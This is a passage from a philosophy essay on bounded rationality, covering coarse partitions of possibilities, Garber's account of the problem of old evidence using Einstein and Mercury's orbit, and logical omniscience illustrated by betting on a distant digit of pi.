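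Not every mistake like this is harmful. If there were only one station, which broadcast only when the whole day would be dry, she would know about the dry days and be undecided about the others, and she would do no worse than with no radio. Geanakoplos showed that an agent never does worse than she would with a coarser partition if three conditions hold: she always counts the true state as possible; in any state she counts as possible, she would rule out at least as much as she does now; and no two of her sets of possibilities partly overlap. If any of these fails, there is some decision in which she would do better knowing less. The original radio example fails the third condition, because "dry all day" belongs to both of her two-member sets.

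### An illustration of the best number of cells

Made-up numbers can show how the effort of processing possibilities leads to a best level of detail. Suppose that dividing the possibilities into *k* cells brings a benefit of 100(1 − 1/k) points and that processing the cells takes away *k* points. The benefit would have this form if, for instance, an agent estimated a quantity between 0 and 100, split the range into *k* equal cells and lost a point for each unit of a cell's width.

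Her net value with k cells is 100 − 100/k − k. Going from nine cells to ten adds 1.11 to the benefit, which is more than the 1 subtracted for each extra cell. Going from ten to eleven adds only 0.91. Ten cells are therefore best, with a net value of 80. The net value falls to 75 with either five cells, which is too coarse, or twenty, which is too fine.

The result depends heavily on the cost. Since *k* cells give 2^k propositions, an agent who checked every proposition separately might pay 2^k instead of *k*. Four cells would then be best, and ten would be a disaster:

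| Cells | Benefit | Net value at cost k | Net value at cost 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| 4 | 75 | 71 | 59 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 48 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | −934 |
| 20 | 95 | 75 | −1,048,481 |

### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues tested whether people balance detail against effort in roughly this way. Their participants steered a dot through mazes on a screen. In their theory, a planner picks some of the obstacles, finds a route as if the others were not there, and then follows it in the real maze. The value of her selection is how well the route works in the real maze, minus one point for each obstacle she included. Each step also subtracts a point, so an obstacle is worth including when leaving it out would waste more than one step.

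In the first experiment, 161 people each went through twelve mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers split the 84 obstacles into those that, according to the theory, a planner would probably include and those she would probably leave out. This split predicted quite well which obstacles had average awareness ratings above the middle of the scale (χ² = 23.03, p = 0.0000016).

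To test whether people were simply remembering the obstacles they passed, the researchers designed four mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best path. They also hid the obstacles once people started moving. Some participants then had to say which of two places had held an obstacle. The theory predicted how often they were right and how confident they were. It still helped predict their answers after the researchers accounted for two control groups. One group had looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning a route, and the other had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along someone else's path. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and the theory predicted which obstacles they looked at and for how long. The planning experiments had 825 participants in all.

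Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other predictors, including distance from the path and two standard search methods. In the first experiment, distance from the path mattered more than the theory's predictions. Dropping distance worsened a standard measure of fit by 1,080 points, while dropping the theory's predictions worsened it by 499. In the four special mazes, which separate the two explanations better, the theory's predictions mattered most on all three measures of memory. I think this is good evidence that people leave out details that don't affect their plans.

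The maze experiments are less direct evidence about partitions. A person who leaves out an obstacle still distinguishes every square of the grid, but she plans as though some blocked squares were open, so her picture of the maze is wrong as well as simple. In most versions she could see every obstacle before she started, so the experiments show how people choose among distinctions they already have.

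### Ignoring a possibility and rounding a credence

An agent who must learn from experience can also benefit from leaving something out. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) models a learner with a fixed number of memory states. Each memory state comes with a guess, and from one day to the next the learner remembers only which memory state she is in.

Suppose one of three picnic spots is the best, each is equally likely to be it, and the commuter has three memory states. Every day a stranger recommends a spot, naming the best one twice as often as either of the others. She guesses each day but never finds out whether she was right. With unlimited memory, she could count the recommendations and eventually be certain. With only three states, she could go with the latest recommendation, which is right 50% of the time. Or she could ignore the third spot and use the spare state as a halfway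 point between the other two, so that she seldom changes her mind. She would then be right nearly 80% of the time if the best spot is one of those two, and never if it is the third. That averages about 53.3%, so she is slightly more accurate when she ignores a spot that is as likely as the others to be the best.

Which strategy is better depends on how good the recommendations are. If strangers name the best spot *r* times as often as each of the others, following the latest recommendation succeeds with probability r/(r + 2), and ignoring a spot succeeds with probability approaching (2/3) × r²/(1 + r²). Ignoring a spot is better when *r* is between 1 and 3. When *r* is 5, ignoring a spot succeeds only 64% of the time, compared with 71% for following the latest recommendation.

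Leung calls a world small when it has few states relative to the learner's memory. With enough memory for a given problem, the best strategy ignores no states and comes close to the Bayesian answer. In bigger worlds, the best strategy may ignore states that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. Somebody watching the commuter's guesses could not tell whether she was ignoring the third spot on purpose or had never heard of it.

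*Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) describes an agent whose credences are coarse. She divides her possible credences into cells and picks one representative for each. When she gets evidence, she finds the cell that contains the ideal Bayesian answer and adopts that cell's representative. For example, she might treat any chance of rain below 0.5 as 0.25 and any higher chance as 0.75.

Jakobsen proved that an agent updates this way if and only if she meets three conditions. First, her response depends only on how likely the evidence is in each state relative to the others. Second, if two signals would each lead her to the same credences, learning that she got one or the other leads her there too. Third, if Bayes' rule would take her exactly to one of her representatives, she adopts it. An ideal Bayesian meets all three conditions but also responds to differences too small to move a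 coarse agent into another cell.

A finer division can leave the agent worse off. With the commuter's original values, a picnic beats the museum whenever the chance of rain is below 0.4. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to move the ideal credence in rain from 0.25 to 0.14 or to 0.36. With the two cells above, her credence stays at 0.25 either way, so she has her picnic and gets 5 on average. Now she splits the lower cell at 0.35, keeping 0.25 as the representative below that point and using 0.45 above it. When the ideal credence is 0.36, she adopts 0.45 and goes to the museum, which is worth 2, although the picnic would have been worth 2.8. Her average falls to 4.6. Jakobsen found that an agent is sure to do at least as well in every decision only if she becomes exactly Bayesian for more of the evidence she might get, so merely getting closer to Bayesian doesn't guarantee this.

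### Can a bounded agent choose how much detail to use?

The agent in the illustration had to know the formulas for benefit and cost to settle on ten cells. In real life she would need time to work them out, and deciding how much time to spend would be another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Binmore, citing the economist Herbert Simon, says there is currently no formal model of how an agent should decide where to use her limited capacity for thinking.

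The models above don't solve this problem for her. Ho and colleagues found the best selection of obstacles by working out a plan for each of the 128 possible selections from seven. One of those selections includes all seven obstacles, so anyone who used this method would solve the full maze along the way and save no effort. The researchers say they are not describing how people do it. Leung's learner has very little memory but commits to the best strategy before the first day, even though finding that strategy is intractable in general. Jakobsen takes no position on where an agent's cells come from.

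One reply is that the agent doesn't have to calculate the right level of detail, because experience may already have taught it to her. Savage thought something close to this, and it fits the maze results. Each trial in the first experiment's data took at most 20 seconds, and people still paid most attention to roughly the right obstacles. But people have a lot of practice at getting around obstacles, and experience may be a poor guide to unfamiliar decisions.

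Another reply is that she only needs to choose roughly the right number of cells, but this holds only if the penalty for using more cells grows slowly. If the penalty is 1 per cell, any number from five to twenty gives her at least 75 of the possible 80. If the penalty is 2^k for k cells, using eight instead of four turns a gain of 59 into a loss of 168.5. The penalty may grow very fast for an agent who has to check her beliefs for consistency.

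She could also start with a coarse description and add distinctions only when she needs them. This works well in a maze. She plans the shortest route as if there were no obstacles, checks it against the map, adds any obstacles it runs into and plans again. Each new plan includes at least one more of the seven obstacles, so she needs at most eight plans instead of 128. If the shortest route around some of the obstacles also avoids the rest, it is the shortest route in the full maze, because adding obstacles can't shorten the shortest route. She may still end up considering an obstacle she could have left out.

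Adding distinctions one at a time fails when they are useful only in combination. Suppose the commuter wants to bring a card game, and has one for an even number of players and one for an odd number. Each of two friends is as likely to come as not, independently of the other. Knowing whether one friend will come doesn't help her choose a game, but if she knows about both, she knows which game to bring. An agent who considered each distinction separately would therefore drop both.

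The regress shows that no bounded agent can be required to find the best level of detail every time, since looking for it uses up the time she was trying to save. She may still choose well, but how well she can do depends a lot on whether she can easily find out that she has left out something important. In the maze, she can check her route against the map before she moves. She has no map for a picnic, so she may learn what she left out only when she gets there.

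## Einstein, Mercury's orbit and the discovery that a theory entails known evidence

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet is closest to the sun moves a little further round each century. Nineteenth-century astronomers could explain most of this movement by the pull of the other planets, but not the last 45 arcseconds (1/3600ths of a degree) per century, give or take 5. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, predicts an extra 43 arcseconds per century. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and physicists still count the result among the best early evidence for the theory.

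The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesian reasoning cannot explain why. Let h be the theory and e the fact about the orbit. On the usual Bayesian account, e confirms h for a person if her credence in h given e is higher than her credence in h. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

Astronomers had known about the orbit for more than half a century, so Einstein's credence in the evidence e was already 1. Someone certain of e stays certain of it when she supposes the theory h is true, so P(e | h) is also 1. Then P(h | e) equals P(h), and the orbit does not confirm the theory. This is the *problem of old evidence*. Glymour's other examples were Copernicus, who argued from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued from laws Kepler had already established.

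Allowing for some uncertainty about an observation hardly helps with the problem of old evidence. If a physicist has credence 0.3 in a theory h and 0.99 in the evidence e, becoming certain of e can raise her credence in h to at most 0.3/0.99, or about 0.303.

### What Einstein found out

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, divided the problem in two. One part concerns people who have long known both the theory and the evidence. Mercury's orbit no longer raises a modern physicist's credence in relativity, yet she still calls it good evidence. Garber thought she could make sense of this by asking how the orbit would have changed her credence if she had not already known about it. That question can be hard to answer. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, notes that knowing the evidence might once have saved her life, in which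 case she would have no credences without it. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, adds that for the orbit to have gone unnoticed, science before Einstein would have had to be very different, and we can't say what physicists trained in that science would have made of his theory.

The other part concerns Einstein himself, whose confidence did rise in 1915. Garber's answer is that Einstein already knew the orbit but learned that year that his theory entails it, which is a case of logical learning. Garber contrasted this with a scientist who builds a theory specially to yield e and knows from the start that it does. Her initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit, so pointing to e later should not raise it.

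An ideal Bayesian can never discover that a theory entails known evidence, because she is logically omniscient. Most Bayesians had accepted logical omniscience as a harmless simplification in a theory of learning from observation. Garber disagreed, because scientists learn from observations partly by working out what their theories entail. He also thought the standard itself was absurd, since not knowing the smallest prime number above a million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

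I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, had suggested another way to model logical learning. When a person finds that h entails e, she sets her credence in e given h to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are coherent. But this does not determine her new credence in h. If she starts with 0.3 in h and 0.2 in "h and e", the two must become equal, but both could end up at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. And in Einstein's case nothing would change, because his credence in e given h was already 1. Garber therefore wanted people to update on "h entails e" just as they update on any other evidence, which requires their credence in it to start below 1.

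### A calculator instead of a robot

Coherence rules out sets of bets that lose in every possible state of the world, so how much logic an agent must know to be coherent depends on which states count as possible. Garber used the term *global Bayesianism* for the project of designing a scientific robot with one language, detailed enough to express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. The robot's possible states are the logically possible worlds, so it must be logically omniscient to be coherent.

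*Local Bayesianism* is more like a pocket calculator for one problem at a time. The user enters only the sentences she is interested in and her credences in them. The calculator treats each sentence as *atomic*, meaning that it has no internal structure, like a letter in algebra. The user chooses her credences based on what the letters stand for, but their meanings are not entered into the calculator. Each possibility is one way of marking all the atomic sentences true or false. Garber doubted that anyone could construct the robot's language, and he pointed out that scientists who use Bayesian methods work on one problem at a time.

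The user can now add a third atomic sentence, x, which stands for "h entails e". Three atomic sentences give eight possibilities, and x is false in four of them. She can therefore doubt x and remain coherent even if h does entail e. In that case, it is mathematically impossible for her to win a bet against x, but her local language includes possibilities in which she would win it.

### What (K*) requires and what Garber proved

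So far x is only a letter. To make sentences of this kind behave like entailments, Garber added a condition he called (K*):

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

This means she gives no credence to any possibility in which A is true, "A entails B" is true and B is false. If she is certain of A and certain that A entails B, she must be certain of B. If she is certain that A entails each of two claims that contradict each other, she must be certain that A is false.

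Garber proved that someone can meet this condition without becoming omniscient again. He took a language whose sentences are built from atomic ones with "and", "or" and "not". For every pair of its sentences A and B, he added a new atomic sentence, "A entails B". His theorem T2 shows that some coherent set of credences satisfies (K*) and gives nearly all of these new sentences a value strictly between 0 and 1. It gives 0 to the rest, in which A is a tautology (true on every line of its truth table) and B is a contradiction.

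T2 does not solve the problem of old evidence. In the proof, Garber gives "A entails B" the credence of another sentence, one that is incompatible with A unless A is a tautology or a contradiction. With those credences, a physicist who learned that her theory entails the orbit would have to conclude that the theory is false. She also could not already be certain of the orbit, because among sentences of the original language he gives credence 1 only to tautologies.

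Another theorem, T3, fills the gap. It applies whenever, as far as the local language can show, e is not a contradiction, h does not rule out e, and e does not entail h. The physicist can then be certain of e, have any credences strictly between 0 and 1 in h and in x, and still become more confident of h when she learns x. In Garber's example, the physicist's credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

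### An example with numbers

Suppose a physicist is certain of e and has these credences:

| | x (h entails e) | not x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not h | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When she finishes the calculation and learns x, she sets the "not x" column to zero and scales up the rest. Her credence in h rises from 0.3 to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 without any new observation.

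Her probability for h rises because she thinks x is more likely if h is true (0.2/0.3, or about 0.67) than if h is false (0.2/0.7, or about 0.29). This may seem odd, because whether some equations entail a certain number is a question of mathematics and doesn't depend on how gravity works. Jeffrey (1983) offers an explanation in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Before she does the calculation, the physicist doesn't know what the theory predicts about Mercury, but she does know that a true theory cannot make a false prediction. So if the theory turns out to predict the wrong orbit, it is false.

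Suppose 0.2 of the 0.5 in the bottom right cell covers cases where the theory predicts a wrong orbit, and the theory predicts nothing about Mercury in the other "not x" cases. Her credence in the theory will then go to 0.5 if it predicts the right orbit, to 0 if it predicts a wrong one, and to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 if it predicts nothing.

With help from other philosophers, Jeffrey proved that discovering that a theory implies the truth about a subject supports the theory under two conditions. The person must not already be sure that the theory implies nothing false about the subject, and learning only that it implies something about the subject must not make her doubt it more. The physicist meets both conditions. If she learned only that the theory makes some prediction about Mercury, her credence in it would rise from 0.3 to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Jeffrey's example of a discovery that should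 not help is that a theory of acupuncture entails the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. Such a theory probably contradicts itself, and so entails everything.

Eells argued that the second condition excludes too many cases. Suppose that wrong predictions account for 0.4 of the 0.5, instead of 0.2. Learning that the theory makes some prediction about Mercury would lower the physicist's credence in it from 0.3 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, since she expects the prediction to be wrong. But learning that it predicts the right orbit would still raise her credence to 0.5, and the success might impress her all the more. Eells doubted that any general condition would pick out exactly the right cases, because so much depends on what the theory and the evidence are about. Garber had also looked for such a condition without finding one.

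### Splitting the theory and the evidence

Now suppose the physicist wants a more detailed language. Let p be the fact about Mercury's orbit and let q be the claim that starlight bends by a certain angle as it passes the sun. As a crude stand-in for the theory, let h be "p and q", and let e be p. For the moment, leave x out and suppose that she is not yet certain of e. Her old cells match the new ones like this:

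| Old cell | New cells |
|---|---|
| h and e | p and q |
| h and not e | none |
| not h and e | p and not q |
| not h and not e | q and not p; neither p nor q |

She gains the ability to take in evidence about starlight, because the last cell splits in two. If she is certain of p and then learns q, she becomes certain of h.

But "h and not e" now means "p and q and not p", which is true in no cell, so she must set P(h and not e) = 0 to be coherent, whatever she thinks about Mercury or starlight. In the old language, she could coherently have given that cell a credence of 0.1.

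Her doubt about x also disappears if x keeps its intended meaning. No cell of the new partition makes h true and e false, so x is true in all of them and her credence in it must be 1. She must therefore reassign the 0.6 she gave to "not x". If she uses the usual rule for new evidence, her credence in h jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 as soon as she changes her language, before she calculates anything. She can no longer coherently describe herself as not yet having noticed that h entails e.

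Garber's system lets her keep x as a separate atomic sentence, next to p and q. The calculator still treats x as a bare letter, so coherence and (K*) still allow her a credence of 0.4 in it. She is then certain that "if h then e" is true but unsure whether logic alone makes it true. Garber admitted that this looks like an informal contradiction, though it is not a formal one. His optional condition (*) rules it out by requiring credence 1 in "A entails B" whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of the original language. Coherence alone therefore forces certainty only in the conditional, and certainty in the entailment also requires (*) or a decision to give x its intended meaning.

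This shows the trade-off without any limit on time. If the physicist uses the coarser language, she can be unsure what her theory entails, but she cannot use evidence about starlight. Switching to the finer language lets her use that evidence, but she then has to treat the entailment as already known. That is harmless here, because anyone can see that "p and q" entails p. Garber thought (*) would also do little harm in practice, because the entailments that matter in science usually depend on structure within the atomic sentences that a local language does not represent. But if she put Einstein's equations and enough mathematics into her language, coherence would require her to be certain of the 43 arcseconds before she started the calculation. The commuter was in the same position when she described her tickets by their prices and their total.

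### Which logical truths the agent must know

Garber's agent still has to be certain of every tautology in her local language, however long. With 138 atomic sentences, she could not check a truth table line by line even on Cherniak's computer. Yet she may doubt a logical truth as simple as "everything that is red is red", because her local language treats it as one unstructured sentence.

Eells sharpened this objection with two pairs of sentences that have the same logical form. The form of the first pair is visible in the local language, so the agent must be certain that if the first sentence is true, so is the second. The form of the other pair is hidden inside atomic sentences, so she may doubt that one entails the other. It is hard to see why a real person would make one inference but miss the other. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this "selective blindness".

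Garber replied that knowing the tautologies of one small language is far from knowing every logical truth. This is a fair reply for a problem with three atomic sentences, whose truth table has eight lines. But what the agent must know then depends, oddly, on how someone set up the problem and not on how hard the inference is. Eells wanted it to depend on the complexity of the inference, and he thought Ian Hacking's looser standard of coherence, which depends on what the agent happens to know, was too weak. He didn't say how to measure complexity, but one candidate would be the levels of belief that Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque later defined, which count how many suppositions an agent must nest inside one another.

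### Whether x really means "entails"

Another worry is that (K*) is too weak to pick out entailment. Garber himself noted that "A and B" would satisfy it just as well as "A entails B". Van Fraassen imagined a stubborn Bayesian who insists that whenever a scientist's credence in a theory rises, she must have updated on *something*, and who then merely gives it a name, which solves nothing. Garber went further by identifying what she updated on as an entailment, but van Fraassen thought he could not justify this if (K*) was his only requirement.

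In Einstein's case, (K*) requires even less than that. If e is certain, "h and e and x" always has the same credence as "h and x", so (K*) holds for h and e whatever x stands for. The physicist's table would satisfy (K*) even if x had nothing to do with entailment and meant, for example, that someone liked the theory.

Van Fraassen tried adding a second condition, modelled on how logicians prove that A entails B by supposing A and deriving B. Roughly, if B is certain given A in every set of credences that the agent could reach from her present ones, then she must be certain that A entails B. He proved that under this condition "A entails B" always has the same credence as "if A then B". This undoes Garber's solution. A physicist who is certain of e gives "h and not e" zero credence, and updating never raises a credence from 0. She must therefore already be certain that h entails e, so she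 cannot discover it later.

This second condition seems too strong. Someone who is certain of Kepler's laws will stay certain of them whatever she supposes about biology, but no hypothesis in biology entails Kepler's laws. Garber had already rejected a similar rule, partly because a person can be certain of "if A then B" merely by being certain that A is false. A better test would use credences in which e is still uncertain, but van Fraassen saw no convincing way to choose them.

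His challenge to say what makes x an entailment is harder to answer. Garber listed several other properties of entailment that do not follow from (K*), such as the principle that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. He could have built more of x's meaning into the calculator by requiring any of them. But he observed that each new requirement leaves the agent less freedom to doubt and brings her closer to logical omniscience.

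### Whether the orbit or the entailment was the evidence

John Earman objected in 1992 that Einstein took Mercury's orbit to be his evidence, not the fact that his theory entails it. Fleisher repeats this objection in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, along with Earman's point that students usually hear that relativity explains the orbit before they learn any details of the theory, so the entailment is old evidence for them too. Even for Einstein, the entailment stopped being evidence in the Bayesian sense once he was certain of it. Fleisher thinks local languages already divide a person's beliefs into parts she uses for different tasks, and that this division could solve the problem without appealing to entailment.

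Garber can reply that he was explaining a change that happened in 1915, not the lasting value of the evidence. To cover both, Eells suggested that something *confirms* a theory when it raises a person's credence in the theory, and remains *evidence* for her afterwards because it once did so. This would make the entailment, but not the orbit, a lasting part of Einstein's evidence. Garber said that someone would have to check the history to see whether scientists were unsure of the entailments at first and whether discovering them made the difference. When Garber presented the paper in Minnesota, Glymour suggested that the facts about Einstein did fit Garber's account. Glymour's own objection was that, although the logical connection was what mattered, its effect on anyone's credence was the least interesting thing about it.

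Howson argued at more length that the orbit itself, rather than the discovery that the theory entails it, was the evidence. In his 1915 paper, Einstein called the orbit "an important confirmation" of his theory. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns the claim that a theory entails some evidence into a statement of arithmetic, and Howson found it bizarre that a fact of arithmetic could confirm a theory of gravity. He accepted that discovering the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of Einstein's greater confidence. But something can make a person more confident in a theory without being evidence for it, as a drug could.

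Howson instead compares how probable the measured orbit is under each theory. Relativity gives 43 arcseconds, well within the measured range of 45 ± 5, so he sets the probability of the measurement at 1. Under Newton's theory there should be no unexplained movement, so the measurement is extremely improbable. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the odds on relativity by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the ratio is only 1,000 and a physicist starts with odds of 1 to 99, a credence of 0.01. Her new odds are about 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91. Howson bases the probabilities of the measurement on the theories and on background knowledge that leaves out the orbit, so it does not matter how long anyone has known about it.

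This explains better than Garber's account does why the orbit is still good evidence a century later. But Einstein's confidence changed when he finished his calculation, even though the likelihood ratio stayed the same. He could not have used the ratio until he knew that his theory gives 43 arcseconds per century, so logical learning is still needed to explain when his credence changed. Howson thought logical omniscience was no more of a problem for probability than for deductive logic, where nobody complains that no method can identify every logical truth. People can recognize a proof when shown one. That is a good defence of coherence as a standard for finished reasoning, but it leaves open what Einstein's credence should have been while he was still calculating.

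Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, kept Garber's strategy but replaced entailment with explanation. They added two sentences to the language, one stating that h explains e satisfactorily and the other that h's nearest competitor does. If a person's credences meet four conditions that Hartmann and Fitelson consider plausible, learning the first sentence raises her credence in h, whether or not she was already certain of e. Howson replied that a person's background knowledge normally includes her standards for a good explanation. If h meets them, that already follows from what she knows, so coherence again requires her to be certain of it. She can be unsure only while her language does not spell out the standards and how h measures up to them, just as the physicist could doubt x only until she split h and e. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive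 Explanation and Garber-Style Solutions to the Problem of Old Evidence*, also finds solutions based on explanation either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation.

Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, write that none of the many proposed solutions is definitive. In their own solution, a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the *only* way to account for what they already know. This fits the history fairly well, since astronomers had tried for decades to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory. It also makes the discovery less purely logical, because to find out whether relativity is the only explanation, a physicist has to work out what its known rivals entail and also judge how likely it is that there is a good rival nobody has thought of.

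## Betting on a distant digit of pi

A stranger on the platform offers the commuter £10 if she can name the thousandth digit of pi after the decimal point. She has a pencil but no phone, and she does not know that the digit is 9. Calculating it by hand would take far more of her time than £10 is worth, so the sensible thing to do is guess. (William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits in the nineteenth century and went wrong after the 527th.)

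Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for guessing the digit. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi imply that the digit is 9, so anyone who is certain of those must be certain of the digit to be coherent. Leonard Savage raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). A person required to bet on a remote digit would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than she could win.

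The theory also gives the wrong value for the computation. If the commuter's credence in each digit is 0.1, a guess is worth £1 to her on average and knowing the digit is worth £10, so finding out is worth up to £9 of effort. An ideal agent already knows the digit and would gain nothing from computing it. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a more dramatic case. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, but Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look, but on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking is a waste.

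### Ten cells, nine of them impossible

The commuter's problem has a natural partition into ten cells, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A credence of 0.1 in each digit is coherent on this partition. The credences sum to 1, and if she paid £1 for a ticket on each digit, with the winning ticket paying £10, she would spend £10 and get £10 back. Nine of the cells are impossible, but their labels don't show which nine.

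The calculation shows it. The fourth decimal digit makes an easier example than the thousandth, because the fraction 355/113 agrees with pi to six decimal places and she can find its digits by long division. At each line she puts a 0 after the last remainder and divides by 113 again:

| Line | Digit |
|---|---|
| 355 = 3 × 113 + 16 | 3 (before the point) |
| 160 = 1 × 113 + 47 | 1 |
| 470 = 4 × 113 + 18 | 4 |
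| 180 = 1 × 113 + 67 | 1 |
| 670 = 5 × 113 + 105 | 5 |

Suppose she adds six sentences to her description, one for each of the five lines and one for the claim that the fraction agrees with pi this far. Together they imply that the fourth digit is 5. If she is certain of all six, she must be certain that the digit is 5 and give the other nine cells no credence.

She doesn't have to be certain for her old credences to become incoherent. "The digit is 5" can be false only if at least one of the six sentences is false, so her doubt about the digit cannot exceed her doubts about the six sentences added together:

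1 − P(the digit is 5) ≤ Σ (1 − P(sentence))

With a credence of 0.99 in each sentence, her credence in 5 must be at least 0.94. To keep it at 0.1, her doubts must add up to at least 0.9, an average of 0.15 for each of the six sentences. But the thousandth digit might take 100,000 lines, and then an average doubt of 9 in a million per line would be enough. Someone who makes mistakes can therefore coherently remain unsure of the result after a long calculation.

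An ideal reasoner can distinguish more possibilities without changing her existing credences or becoming incoherent, because she never gave credence to an impossible cell. The commuter did, so there may be no coherent way to extend her credences on the ten cells to the larger set of sentences.

Haim Gaifman built a theory on this idea in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His agent has credences over a *local algebra*, which comes from a limited set of sentences, and she has to respect only the logical relations it represents. Each sentence she adds can bring new constraints, so she may have to revise credences that were coherent before. As with Garber's local languages, coherence is relative to what someone has chosen to write down, so the commuter could keep her credence of 0.1 indefinitely by never writing down the long division.

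### What is possible for a particular person

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a paper that followed Savage's in the same 1967 journal issue, Hacking (2012) instead changed what counts as possible. Something is *personally possible* for an agent unless she knows that it is false, so all ten digits are personally possible for the commuter until she works out which one is right. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, sums up how this changes the laws of probability. An agent must be certain of a logical truth only when she knows it is one, and she must give "A or B" the sum of her credences in A and B only when she knows that A and B cannot both be true.

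Hacking left out any rule that a person knows whatever follows from what they already know. He thought such rules lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, rebuilt the two main arguments for coherence, the betting argument and the accuracy argument, by counting only the worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, reasoning or some other means. In both arguments, a person is irrational if some alternative would be better in every world that counts. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the best choice with the rational one. If all and only the logically possible worlds counted, people would be irrational for not using proofs they have never seen.

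Scoring the commuter's credences shows the difference this makes. The score is again the sum of their squared distances from the truth over the ten digits, and lower is better.

| | 0.1 in every digit | 0.19 in 9 and 0.09 in each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| The digit is 9 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| The digit is something else | 0.900 | 0.929 |

The digit is 9 in every logically possible world. If only those worlds count, the credences on the right are always better and the commuter is irrational. But if every digit she hasn't ruled out counts, and she has ruled out none of the ten, those credences are worse in nine cases out of ten.

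More generally, a set of credences survives both arguments exactly when it is a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the worlds treated as possible. Bruno de Finetti proved this for bets, and Joel Predd and colleagues proved it for accuracy. The commuter's credences pass because they are the equally weighted average of the truth values in her ten worlds. Pettigrew uses the name *Personal Probabilism* for the requirement that a person's credences pass this test in her personally possible worlds.

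The requirement becomes stricter as she learns. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, and the third is the first two joined by "or", though the agent hasn't noticed. For the commuter, the sentences might be "the digit is 2", "the digit is 3" and "the digit solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0". Before she factors the equation, she can coherently have credence 0.1 in each of the first two and 0.05 in the third. Once she sees that 2 and 3 are the only solutions, her credence in the third must be the sum of her credences in the other two.

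In Garber's account, she must already have a credence in a sentence such as "the solutions are 2 and 3" and then learn that it is true. Pettigrew also allows her to learn by ruling out worlds directly, even if none of her sentences describes what she has learned. His rule for such cases, *superconditioning*, requires that her old credences can be spread over her personally possible worlds in some way that yields her new ones when she removes the worlds she has ruled out and scales up her credences in the rest.

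Suppose she started with a credence of 0.5 in the sentence about the equation, because she had no idea whether the digit solved it. After she factors the equation, this rule allows her any credence from 0 to 0.2 in "the digit is 2", depending on how she divided the 0.5 among the possible digits. Her credence stays at 0.1 if she treated the equation and the digit as independent, but the rule doesn't require this, even though she learns nothing about pi by factoring an equation.

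### Whether Hacking's norm demands too little

Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that on Hacking's view a person counts as rational as long as she is not aware of being incoherent. The commuter could find the fourth digit of pi in a minute, but if she doesn't bother, she still counts as rational with a credence of 0.1 that it is 5.

Pettigrew replies with Good's theorem, an answer he traces to Hacking's original paper. Reasoning takes time and effort, but an agent should still do it if she expects the gain to outweigh them. Calculating the fourth digit would take the commuter a minute and is worth £9 to her, so guessing would be irrational. The thousandth digit is worth the same £9 but would take far longer, so she may guess, which is the answer needed for Savage's puzzle.

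The same test can give different results for two people. Pettigrew has worked through De Morgan's laws, two basic rules about "and", "or" and "not", a hundred times, so he would be irrational to doubt them. A first-year student might not be irrational to doubt them, because checking them would take her much more effort. An agent who could reason without effort would have to know every logical truth, but she might still not know what the weather is, because finding out would mean going outside.

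But the agent uses her own credences to estimate the gain from calculating. Suppose that, for no good reason, the commuter has credence 0.99 that the fourth digit is 3. A guess then seems to be worth £9.90, and calculating seems to add only 10p. Her credences pass Hacking's test, and Pettigrew's gives her hardly any reason to check them. So the more confident she is in a mistake, the less reason she has to look for it. The standard theory at least ruled out such groundless confidence in mathematics, although, as a defender could point out, ordinary coherence allows it about the weather.

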